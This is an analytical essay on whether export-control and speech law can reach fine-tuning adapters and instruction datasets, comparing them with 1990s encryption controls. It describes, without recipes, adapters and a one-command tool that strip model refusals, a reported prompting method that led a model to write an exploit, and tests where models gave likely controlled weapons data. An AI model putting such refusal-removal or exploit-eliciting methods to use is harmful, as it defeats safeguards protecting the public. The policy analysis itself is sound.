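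Larger projects are affordable too. *Alif* (2025) describes adapting a language model to Urdu in 39 hours on one rented processor for less than $100. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a total rental cost of $88.60 for a research project on fine-tuning, which used consumer graphics cards for 109 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the s1K training run described earlier would cost about $14.

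These are computing costs for harmless projects. They don't account for wages or the skill needed to choose good examples and judge whether the result works. Commercial AI services may also refuse to remake a harmful dataset, though an altered open-weight model might do it.

How hard an artifact is to remake also depends on what makes it valuable. A few hundred examples can weaken refusals in some models, and many people could write them. But if a dataset contains results from unpublished experiments, someone without a copy would have to find one or repeat the experiments, and training costs would hardly matter. That makes removing copies much more worthwhile.

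Better software can also reduce the skill needed to alter a model. According to 10a Labs, changing a model's refusals took working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a free program made it possible with one command. Producers had published about 89 altered originals a month over the previous 22 months, compared with about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The program can't account for the whole increase, because only a little over half of the new models were made with it and the rest still came to more than 89 a month.

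### Adapters without a training run

Some methods produce an adapter without training it. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) measured how a model's internal activity differs between types of request and turned the difference into a rank-1 adapter that strengthens refusals. They could reuse it on other fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Fine-tuning had lowered the safety scores of a group of small Llama models by an average of 4.9 points, and the adapter raised them by 8.5. They built the adapter to make models safer, but they warn about the risks of publishing such adapters, and others have used similar methods to remove refusals.

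Other systems generate an adapter from a written description. They use a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. Once developers have trained the hypernetwork on many examples, it can produce a new adapter in a single pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes one that works from a document. A frozen language model processes the document, and a generator turns the combined internal activity from all the model's layers into a full set of LoRA weights. With this adapter loaded, the same model answers questions about the document without processing it again.

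*LatentSkill* (2026) lists several systems similar to this one. Charakorn and colleagues built one in 2025 that starts from a task description and another in 2026 that starts from a document. Zhao and colleagues' version turns written skills into adapters for software engineering, and the system in *LatentSkill* does the same for agents more generally. Generating adapters this way is hard because, as *SHINE* (2026) explains, the generator has to translate the meaning of a text into precise changes to an entire model, and do it quickly enough to be worth using instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The published systems handle ordinary documents and tasks. It is not yet known whether one could generate an adapter with a seriously harmful effect.

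If a generator could produce an adapter from a few paragraphs of text, anyone with that text, the generator and the right base model could recreate the adapter whenever they wanted, and deleting it would achieve nothing. The generator takes far more work to build than any one adapter, so it might be easier to control, at least until its developers publish it.

### Three tests for any rule

Three questions help to judge whether a rule can control something that spreads in these ways.

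To enforce a rule against a harmful file, somebody has to pick it out from hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. A list of hashes can identify only exact copies. A definition based on what the artifact does could also cover repackaged and remade versions, but then somebody has to load each suspect file into a suitable base model and test it.

A rule can bind only a person or company that the authorities can find, that is within their jurisdiction and that can comply. A large hosting company usually meets these conditions. A thousand producers, most of whom have published one model under a username, are much harder to reach, and so is anyone with a private copy.

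Even with a rule in place, a would-be user may be able to find a copy on another site, get one from a friend, or remake the artifact in a training run that costs less than $100. The rule can still be useful if these alternatives take more time, money or skill than the user has, but it does very little if a quick search turns up another copy.

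## Whether export control law reaches adapters and datasets

Governments already restrict the export of information as well as goods, so export control is the natural tool to try first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The State Department separately administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and their technical data.

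Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), emailing a file to another country is an export, but sharing one domestically can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence.

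Export control law requires a permit for only some adapters and datasets, depending on whether the file is software or technology, whether it is "required" for an item on the control list, whether it is already public, and where it is being sent.

### Taking an artifact through the EAR

The control list groups software, meaning programs, separately from technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the statutory definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item. An adapter contains learned numbers rather than instructions to a computer, so it fits better under technology, and the bureau put model weights in that group when it wrote a control on them in 2025. The EAR's definition of technology also includes the word "models", though Mayer Brown points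 out that the word has been there since at least 1996, when nobody had today's AI in mind.

Export control law counts the information in a dataset as technology only if someone needs it to make or use an item, so a dataset of a thousand polite emails would not qualify.

Most controls on technology also apply only to information linked to a listed item. The test comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which about forty states use to coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. As quoted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it covers information required "for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of the listed item. A dataset could meet this test if it taught a model something specific to such an item. For example, one US entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", a kind of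 hacking tool, with exemptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. An unpublished set of worked examples on building such tools might well fall under that entry.

An adapter that weakens a model's refusals or makes it deceptive is much harder to place on the control list, because it contains nothing specific to a radar, a centrifuge or any other listed item. The list covers items with technical specifications and does not include harmful model behavior.

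A file that passes both tests is still outside the EAR if it is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the regulation, this exclusion covers unclassified technology or software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security lists several ways to publish, including posting on a public website and submitting a "computer-readable dataset" for publication. In its answers to common questions, the Bureau states that copyright does not count as a restriction. The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files used to make firearms, but none for adapters or instruction datasets.

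Under the EAR, anyone may post a controlled file publicly online, even though sending the same file privately to one person abroad can be an offence. The rule exists because controls on widely available information would be futile and would obstruct research and public debate. Some cases are unclear. For example, a file that its owner releases only to approved users, as on some Hugging Face pages, is probably not published in this sense.

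An unpublished file that is not on the list can still be controlled because of its destination. SIPRI describes "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for the missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. US rules add military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. Emailing an unpublished adapter to a foreign biological weapons programme could therefore require a permit, whatever the adapter contained. These US controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, so they generally do not cover published files. But US law also restricts some activities of US persons, so an American who helped a weapons programme use a public adapter might still break the law.

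### When training data could qualify

SIPRI's 2026 analysis gives the fullest account of how ordinary export control definitions would apply to training data. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes technical data such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals, and SIPRI thinks this could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained models. General-purpose algorithms would nearly always fail the "required" test because they have so many uses, and raw data would usually fail it too.

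Curation strengthens the case for applying export controls to a dataset. Developers select, label, structure and add to their data to get good results, and with each step the dataset reflects more of what they want the model to do. If a company prepared a collection of infrared pictures of armoured vehicles, labelled by type and distance, for a missile's guidance system, it would be fairly easy to argue that the missile's performance depends on that collection. SIPRI notes that many arms producers make or commission their own datasets in this way, which helps regulators. A general collection of street photographs would not qualify for control, even if an arms producer used it.

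Small instruction datasets suit this approach better than large ones because someone has usually chosen their records for a purpose. The value of s1K, for instance, came largely from the choice of 1,000 questions out of 59,000. The definition of "required" depends on what the information contributes to the item, so a dataset can meet it even if a different thousand examples would do nearly as well. An exporter might object that such a dataset is replaceable, but many blueprints have substitutes too.

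Enforcement is a bigger problem than definition. Customs officers cannot see a file transfer, so SIPRI expects authorities to rely on audits and digital forensics. It also warns that some researchers may not realise they are exporters. It recommends that governments publish guidance on when data and models meet the tests, and that they consider list entries for specific sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Such entries would cover some datasets more clearly but would still exclude anything in the public domain.

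### Weapons data written by a model

A dataset of weapons information is the clearest case of a dataset that needs an export licence because of its content. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data needed to design, develop, operate or produce a defence article. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it makes no legal difference whether an engineer or an AI model wrote the data, since a missile guidance schematic is equally dangerous either way.

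The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The testers worked with a specialist who had previously assessed whether items fall under ITAR for the State Department. They asked straightforward questions about several categories of weapon, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check that the information was correct. That may also matter legally, because it is hard to see how instructions that don't work could be "necessary" to produce a weapon.

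When a foreign user gets controlled data from a chatbot, it is not obvious who the exporter is. Just Security concludes that it is probably the company that runs the model, which could face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model into answering. If someone collected such answers into an instruction dataset, ITAR could cover each record. The dataset would be easier to regulate than the chatbot in that it has a sender and its text stays the same while a specialist examines it. But deciding whether a piece of information is controlled typically takes hours of expert work, so checking a thousand varied records would be slow and expensive.

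The maker might claim that everything in the dataset was already public because the model learned from public text, but Just Security gives several reasons why this defence can fail. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. ITAR also has a narrower test than the EAR for what counts as public, recognising only certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and some university research. Weapons data posted on an open website might therefore remain under ITAR, even though such posting would normally take civilian technology outside the EAR.

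An adapter trained on the same records is a harder case. Adapters can store facts, so sending one abroad could transfer the controlled information in a form that nobody can read directly. The definition of technology doesn't require information to be legible, but a violation would be much harder to prove than with the dataset. Investigators would have to load the adapter into the right base model and extract the information, which might come out incomplete or contain mistakes.

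### The control on model weights

The United States came closest to controlling adapters by name in January 2025, in a rule aimed at something much larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added ECCN 4E091 to the control list, an entry covering the parameters, or weights, of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporting them to any country would require a license. An exception covered companies based in the United States or 18 allied and partner territories, if they met security conditions and kept the weights out of certain countries, including China. For most other exporters, the bureau would apply a presumption of denial.

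The bureau used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control would not work. It wanted to examine every export of a model above the threshold because weights are easy to copy, and it would be hard to stop them from spreading after even one diversion.

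The rule also depended on weights being hard to remake. The bureau reasoned that adversaries who lacked the weights could not train their own without thousands of advanced chips. It extended the control to some models trained abroad because their developers used chips made with US technology. Neither argument works for a typical adapter, which someone else can train again in minutes or hours on a few rented processors.

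The entry excludes published weights because the bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. It also excludes models made by retraining a published one, provided the extra training stays within an allowance. Under the regulatory text, the allowance is either 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever is higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text governs.) The entry also excludes any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. This can raise the entry's threshold, so the control covers fewer models as open-weight models improve.

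A small fine-tuning run is nowhere near any of these limits. The table compares them with the runs estimated earlier.

| Training or limit | Operations | Multiple of the small run |
|---|---|---|
| Small supervised fine-tuning run | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Long reinforcement learning run for a tiny adapter | 6 × 10¹⁸ | about 40 |
| Initial training of Qwen2-7B | 3 × 10²³ | about 2 million |
| Lowest retraining allowance | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | about 180 million |
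| Threshold of ECCN 4E091 | 10²⁶ | about 700 million |

Someone could therefore fine-tune an open-weight model more than a hundred million times before using up the allowance. The entry does not cover adapters for open-weight models, whether or not they are harmful.

The export control on model weights does not cover instruction datasets either, since they contain no learned parameters. Collecting and curating data also does not count towards a model's operations, although it may take most of the effort in a small project.

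Data written by another AI model complicates the count. If more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single generating model, the operations spent generating that data count towards the total. If the generating model is closed-weight, its own training counts as well. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model on a thousand unpublished answers from a closed model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training on those answers makes up a tiny fraction of 1% of all the operations used to train the small model, but 100% of those used in the fine-tuning. If the 10% test applied to the fine-tuning alone, the closed model's training would push the total over the threshold. The smaller figure looks right, because the definition of operations covers initial and later training together. But the drafters evidently had whole models in mind, and it is unclear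 how the definition applies to an adapter saved as a separate file. Publishing the answers would avoid the problem, since the provision applies only to unpublished data.

### An adapter for a controlled closed model

The entry's reach is least clear for an adapter whose base model is itself controlled. The entry does not mention adapters, but it defines a parameter as "any value learned during training", which describes the values in an adapter. Fine-tuning counts as training, and anyone who loads the adapter is running a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total. Read literally, the entry would cover the adapter's values as parameters of a controlled model, even if there were only 13 of them. The retraining allowance would not exempt them, because it applies only to models derived from published ones.

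An exporter would answer that the adapter is not the model. It contains none of the base model's weights, its own training may have taken 10¹⁷ operations, and it is useless without the base model. The rule's wording favours control, but its purpose counts against it, because the bureau wanted to keep the abilities of the most advanced models from adversaries, and an adapter alone does not provide them.

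Whether export controls cover adapters should seldom matter while the base model stays secure. If a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model but keeps the adapters on its own servers, customers have no file to export. If the model's weights leaked, the question would matter a great deal, because an adapter of a few megabytes could remove the safeguards from every stolen copy. Even then, the adapter's maker could post it on a public website and argue that the export control entry no longer covered it because it had been published.

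This question has so far been theoretical. Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the audit office that works for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commentators often describe the 2025 rule as repealed, and for exporters the practical difference has been small, but a later administration could in principle begin to enforce it while it remains in effect.

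### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Commerce restricted AI models in June 2026, it used other powers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce ordered the company to get a permit before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

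The government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The government's side considered the method far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

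Anthropic later tested other models, including some of its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily find elsewhere.

Commerce gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also let the bureau tell a company that it needs a permit when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this risk in the letter, naming China and Russia. Commerce has sent such "is informed" letters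 fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

The main legal objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software this way. The Harvard Law Review essay adds a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology does not release it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

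Commerce had some possible replies. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of controlled technology, so the order was easier to defend where it covered foreign employees who could handle the weights directly. He also suggests that some answers might themselves be technology, if they contained information necessary for making hacking tools. The Harvard Law Review essay considers a third argument, based on distillation, which means training one model on answers collected from another. In effect, distillation turns access to a model into an instruction dataset. But the essay doubts that this makes every exchange an export. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

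Other objections concerned the breadth of the order and how Commerce made it. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order applied to everyone who was not a US person, and according to Mayer Brown it identified no controlled item for which the models were necessary. Four House members asked in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

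On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, saying that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, which it reported blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

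The order could bind Anthropic because the company ran the models and was able to turn them off within hours. But anyone who knew the prompts could still try them on other models or describe them to somebody else, and the eventual remedy was a change on Anthropic's servers. An adapter that weakens refusals resembles those prompts more than it resembles Fable 5, because it is small and easy to pass on. If it works on an open-weight model, there may be no company that could stop people using it by complying with an order.

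Foreign users who lost Fable 5 could also turn to open-weight models that Commerce had no means of switching off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run the day after the order, and presents the release as a response to it. Z.ai could not have trained such a model overnight, so the order can have affected at most the timing and marketing of the release.

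## What happened to export controls on encryption

The EAR generally does not cover public software, but encryption is an exception. The exception is left over from when the United States required a permit to export strong encryption of any kind, including programs a few pages long. Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, is small, easy to copy and fairly easy to rewrite from a published description. This makes the controls on it the closest precedent for controls on adapters and datasets.

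### What the controls covered

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption under its munitions list, alongside tanks, radar and body armour. The list covered software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Because the entry defined software by what it could do, it covered a student's program as well as a company's product. Anyone unsure whether an item was on the list could ask the department, and a statute barred courts from reviewing the answer.

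The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts them, told the court that the spread of encryption products would help intelligence targets keep their communications secret.

In practice, officials judged whether encryption was too strong to export by the length of its key. A key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try every possible key. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The times below assume a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

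| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

For much of the 1990s, companies could export mass-market software from the United States fairly easily if it used 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit keys. Key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, had a separate limit of 512 bits. This limit was higher because key exchange relies on mathematical problems that attackers can solve without trying every key, so it needs longer keys for similar security.

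Key length was a convenient limit because anyone could check it from a product's specification. But a key short enough for the NSA to break would, within a few years, be short enough for other people to break too. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Three years later, campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

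Adapters and instruction datasets have no equivalent of key length. File size and training computation are just as easy to measure, but neither indicates how much harm an adapter could do.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with printed source code for several encryption algorithms. The department said it did not. A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department replied that the disk was a munition. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

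The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. The court assumed that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered the code, but found that the government was regulating the disk for what it enabled foreign targets to do, not for any ideas it expressed. Such a rule only has to serve a substantial government interest and restrict speech no more than necessary.

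Karn argued that the control was pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. The judge declined to examine this argument, treating it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. The judge also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

PGP shows how little that extra effort could matter. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the free email encryption program in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997, supporters legally exported a later version as more than 6,000 printed pages. About 70 volunteers in Europe spent over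 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, then released a working program that anyone outside the United States could download.

An adapter could also be exported on paper. At 3,000 characters a page, the rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B would fill about 3,400 pages. This is unnecessary today because an ordinary web posting normally takes a file outside the EAR.

### From the munitions list to ordinary trade

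In late 1996, President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption was no longer officially a weapon, but Commerce still treated it more harshly than other software, as the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes. Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. The usual exceptions for public software, university research and products already available abroad did not apply. Printed code could still be exported freely, but the government reserved the right to restrict it if it was easy to scan.

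Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days either to decide or to refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

The Commerce Department gave up most of this system in January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption products with keys of any length to any foreign customer other than a government, after a single technical review. They could ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau told them otherwise. Widely sold retail products could go to foreign governments too. Restrictions remained on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

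Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty did not need a review. Its publisher only had to email the bureau a copy or a web address. The bureau added that posting code for anyone to download would not, by itself, count as knowingly sending it to a forbidden user. This was a sensible concession, since a publisher cannot know who will download a file.

Trade was a major reason for the change. According to the rule's introduction, the change would give US companies new opportunities and protect them if the European Union freed its own encryption trade first. Later that year, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) also lifted export controls on free programs compiled from published source code.

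Companies had to follow some of the rules for longer. Mass-market products with keys over 64 bits stayed in a more tightly controlled category until June 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), and these products still needed a 30-day review after that.

### The rule that survives

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still requires an export license to send controlled encryption anywhere except Canada, although a standing exception covers most products. Published source code is outside the Export Administration Regulations, but if it uses "non-standard cryptography", this exclusion applies only if the publisher emails the bureau and a second official contact, which the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* identifies as being at the NSA. The email must contain a copy of the code or its web address. A publisher who sent the address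 has to write again only if it changes, while one who sent a copy must send another whenever the encryption functions change.

Non-standard cryptography generally means a method that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's briefing. Before March 2021, publishers had to send a notification for standard methods too. The bureau's guidance page, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, still reads as if they do, but the regulation now requires notification only for non-standard cryptography.

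Programmers compile source code, which people can read, into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Under the current eCFR text, published object code for controlled encryption is outside the EAR only if its source code is also public and meets the notification rule.

A similar rule for artifacts would exempt a published adapter from controls only if its maker also published the training data. Inspectors could then read the data. But if the data were the dangerous part, the rule would reward the maker for publishing it.

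The notification duty is a small burden on publishers and lets the government learn what new encryption exists, but it does not stop anyone from getting the code. In 2011 the bureau removed some free compiled programs from the EAR because anyone could already download them. The bureau said the change would have "no effect on export control policy", as quoted in Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* (2011).

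### What the controls achieved

The controls failed if the aim was to keep strong encryption away from foreigners who wanted it. PGP was available abroad the whole time the government was investigating its author. Several scholars had trouble with the State Department over publishing their work, according to evidence in the Bernstein case, but the code still spread.

The controls had much more effect on companies. A software company had staff, offices and foreign sales to lose, and it needed the government's goodwill for its next product. The Ninth Circuit quotes a 1996 National Research Council study in which vendors described themselves as "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Other companies found it simpler to sell a single product with weak encryption everywhere.

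Some historians and officials therefore think the controls worked for a while, because they delayed strong encryption in the products most people used. This is plausible, since few people in the 1990s installed PGP and most accepted whatever protection came with their software. But it is hard to say how long the controls delayed it, because other things also slowed adoption. A patent on one of the main methods of key exchange lasted until September 2000, and many customers were not yet asking for encryption.

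The delay also caused security problems much later. Web servers continued to support the weak "export" ciphers long after the law stopped requiring them, so that old browsers could still connect. In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter the first messages of a connection so that the server offered a 512-bit export key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing and read or change the traffic. A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. Both attacks worked against Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the policy had ended.

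### Code as speech

The controls also led to the main court rulings on whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. He also described the method in a mathematical paper and later in step-by-step English instructions. The State Department at first required a permit for all three, but later dropped the requirement for the paper.

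Snuffle was partly a protest against export rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein showed that a little extra code could turn almost any strong hash function into an encryption program, and Snuffle was that code. It did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own, but the government still classified it as a munition. An adapter similarly cannot work without its base model, but that would not necessarily protect it from control.

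In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The permit system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which US courts very rarely allow. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that decisions could take indefinitely long and that courts could not review them. It also held that code's useful function does not cancel out its expression, rejecting the government's argument that code loses its protection because it can control a computer.

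The ruling was deliberately narrow. The majority took no position on object code, because Snuffle contained none and nobody had given evidence that people use object code to express ideas. The majority considered the English instructions, if anything, "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than the source code. The dissenting judge thought that nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to run it, and that exporting it is therefore more like supplying a tool than speaking.

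The opinion no longer has legal force because the full court withdrew it in September 1999 on agreeing to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Commerce then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but lost in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him, so the court never decided whether they were constitutional. A government lawyer had assured the judge that researchers would not have to send an email every time they changed an algorithm, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003).

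The other main case produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a permit to export an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also accepted that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

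*Junger* requires more evidence from the government than *Karn*. The Sixth Circuit said that the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. This would be difficult to show for a rule on an artifact that anyone can copy from another site or remake for less than $100. Under *Karn*, the government would not have to show it, because the court left that judgement to the President.

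### Weights and datasets as speech

No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they generally are not. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights mainly to make a computer run a model. Weights are like object code in this respect, since even an expert learns almost nothing by reading billions of numbers.

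Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because researchers learn a lot by studying them. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, nearly every object and action would qualify. Rozenshtein also distinguishes weights from scientific data, which can be just as unreadable, like the raw output of a seismograph, on the grounds that data describes the world, while weights are mainly used to operate a machine.

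Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, and a ban on its weights could violate that right if they had no other way to run it. Someone might also distribute weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still restrict the distribution for an important reason unrelated to the message.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. In a 2026 post about the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it argues that limits on access to AI models raise "the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the old limits on encryption. It says that people need such tools to express themselves, and that officials can easily abuse export controls without clear standards. EFF suspects that the order was punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic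 spying.

These arguments are mostly about people's access to a working model, so they do not rebut Rozenshtein's point that nobody can read the weights. The worry about official discretion is stronger and echoes the majority opinion in *Bernstein*, but the judges in the majority objected to discretion over expression. If a file of weights is not expression, a court might accept a vague permit rule for it, as courts do for many physical goods.

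For a typical adapter, Rozenshtein has the better argument, because nobody reads its numbers and its only ordinary use is to change how a model runs. The case is harder when someone wants to change an open-weight model on their own computer. Rozenshtein plays down the right to use a model because most people reach one through a company's servers and never need its weights, but this person does need the adapter file or the means to make one. The case is also harder if a research paper prints the 13 numbers from a TinyLoRA experiment, because requiring a permit to publish them would look much like requiring one to publish an equation.

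An instruction dataset has a much stronger claim to protection. It is text in ordinary language, like Bernstein's English instructions, and anyone can read it. The government could argue that the text exists only to train a model, but a dataset controls a computer even less directly than source code does, because someone must first choose a base model and train it on the data. The claim is probably weaker for a dataset of 800,000 machine-written answers that no person has read, though a court might still see expression in how someone chose and arranged them.

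The government can sometimes restrict even protected speech. The Ninth Circuit notes that a prior restraint may be lawful if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A dataset of working instructions for a biological weapon might meet that standard, but one that makes a model more willing to answer rude questions would not.

US law could therefore draw the same line between datasets and adapters as it drew between Karn's book and disk. The government would find it easier to restrict an adapter than the dataset used to train it, even though anyone with that dataset and a suitable base model could train the adapter again. Training a small adapter can take less than a minute, whereas European volunteers needed over a thousand hours to turn printed pages back into PGP.

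### How far the comparison goes

The encryption controls worked mainly by restricting companies that sold finished products, and did very little to stop individuals from sharing code. Controls on adapters and instruction datasets would probably work the same way, because large hosting sites and AI companies have far more to lose by breaking the rules than people who publish under usernames.

But slowing down companies was more useful against encryption than it would be against harmful artifacts. The NSA monitored many people, most of whom used whatever encryption their software provided, so weak defaults gave it access to a lot of traffic even though careful targets escaped. A harmful adapter is dangerous mainly when used by the few people who go looking for it, and they resemble the early users of PGP, whom the controls hardly affected.

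Controls on encryption and controls on AI artifacts also differ in the harm they can do. Encryption protects the person who uses it, so restricting its export made the public less safe, and the attacks of 2015 showed that the damage could last for years. Few people would be worse off without an adapter whose only purpose is to weaken refusals. But security teams could use a dataset on software vulnerabilities to find and fix flaws, so banning it could leave their systems more exposed.

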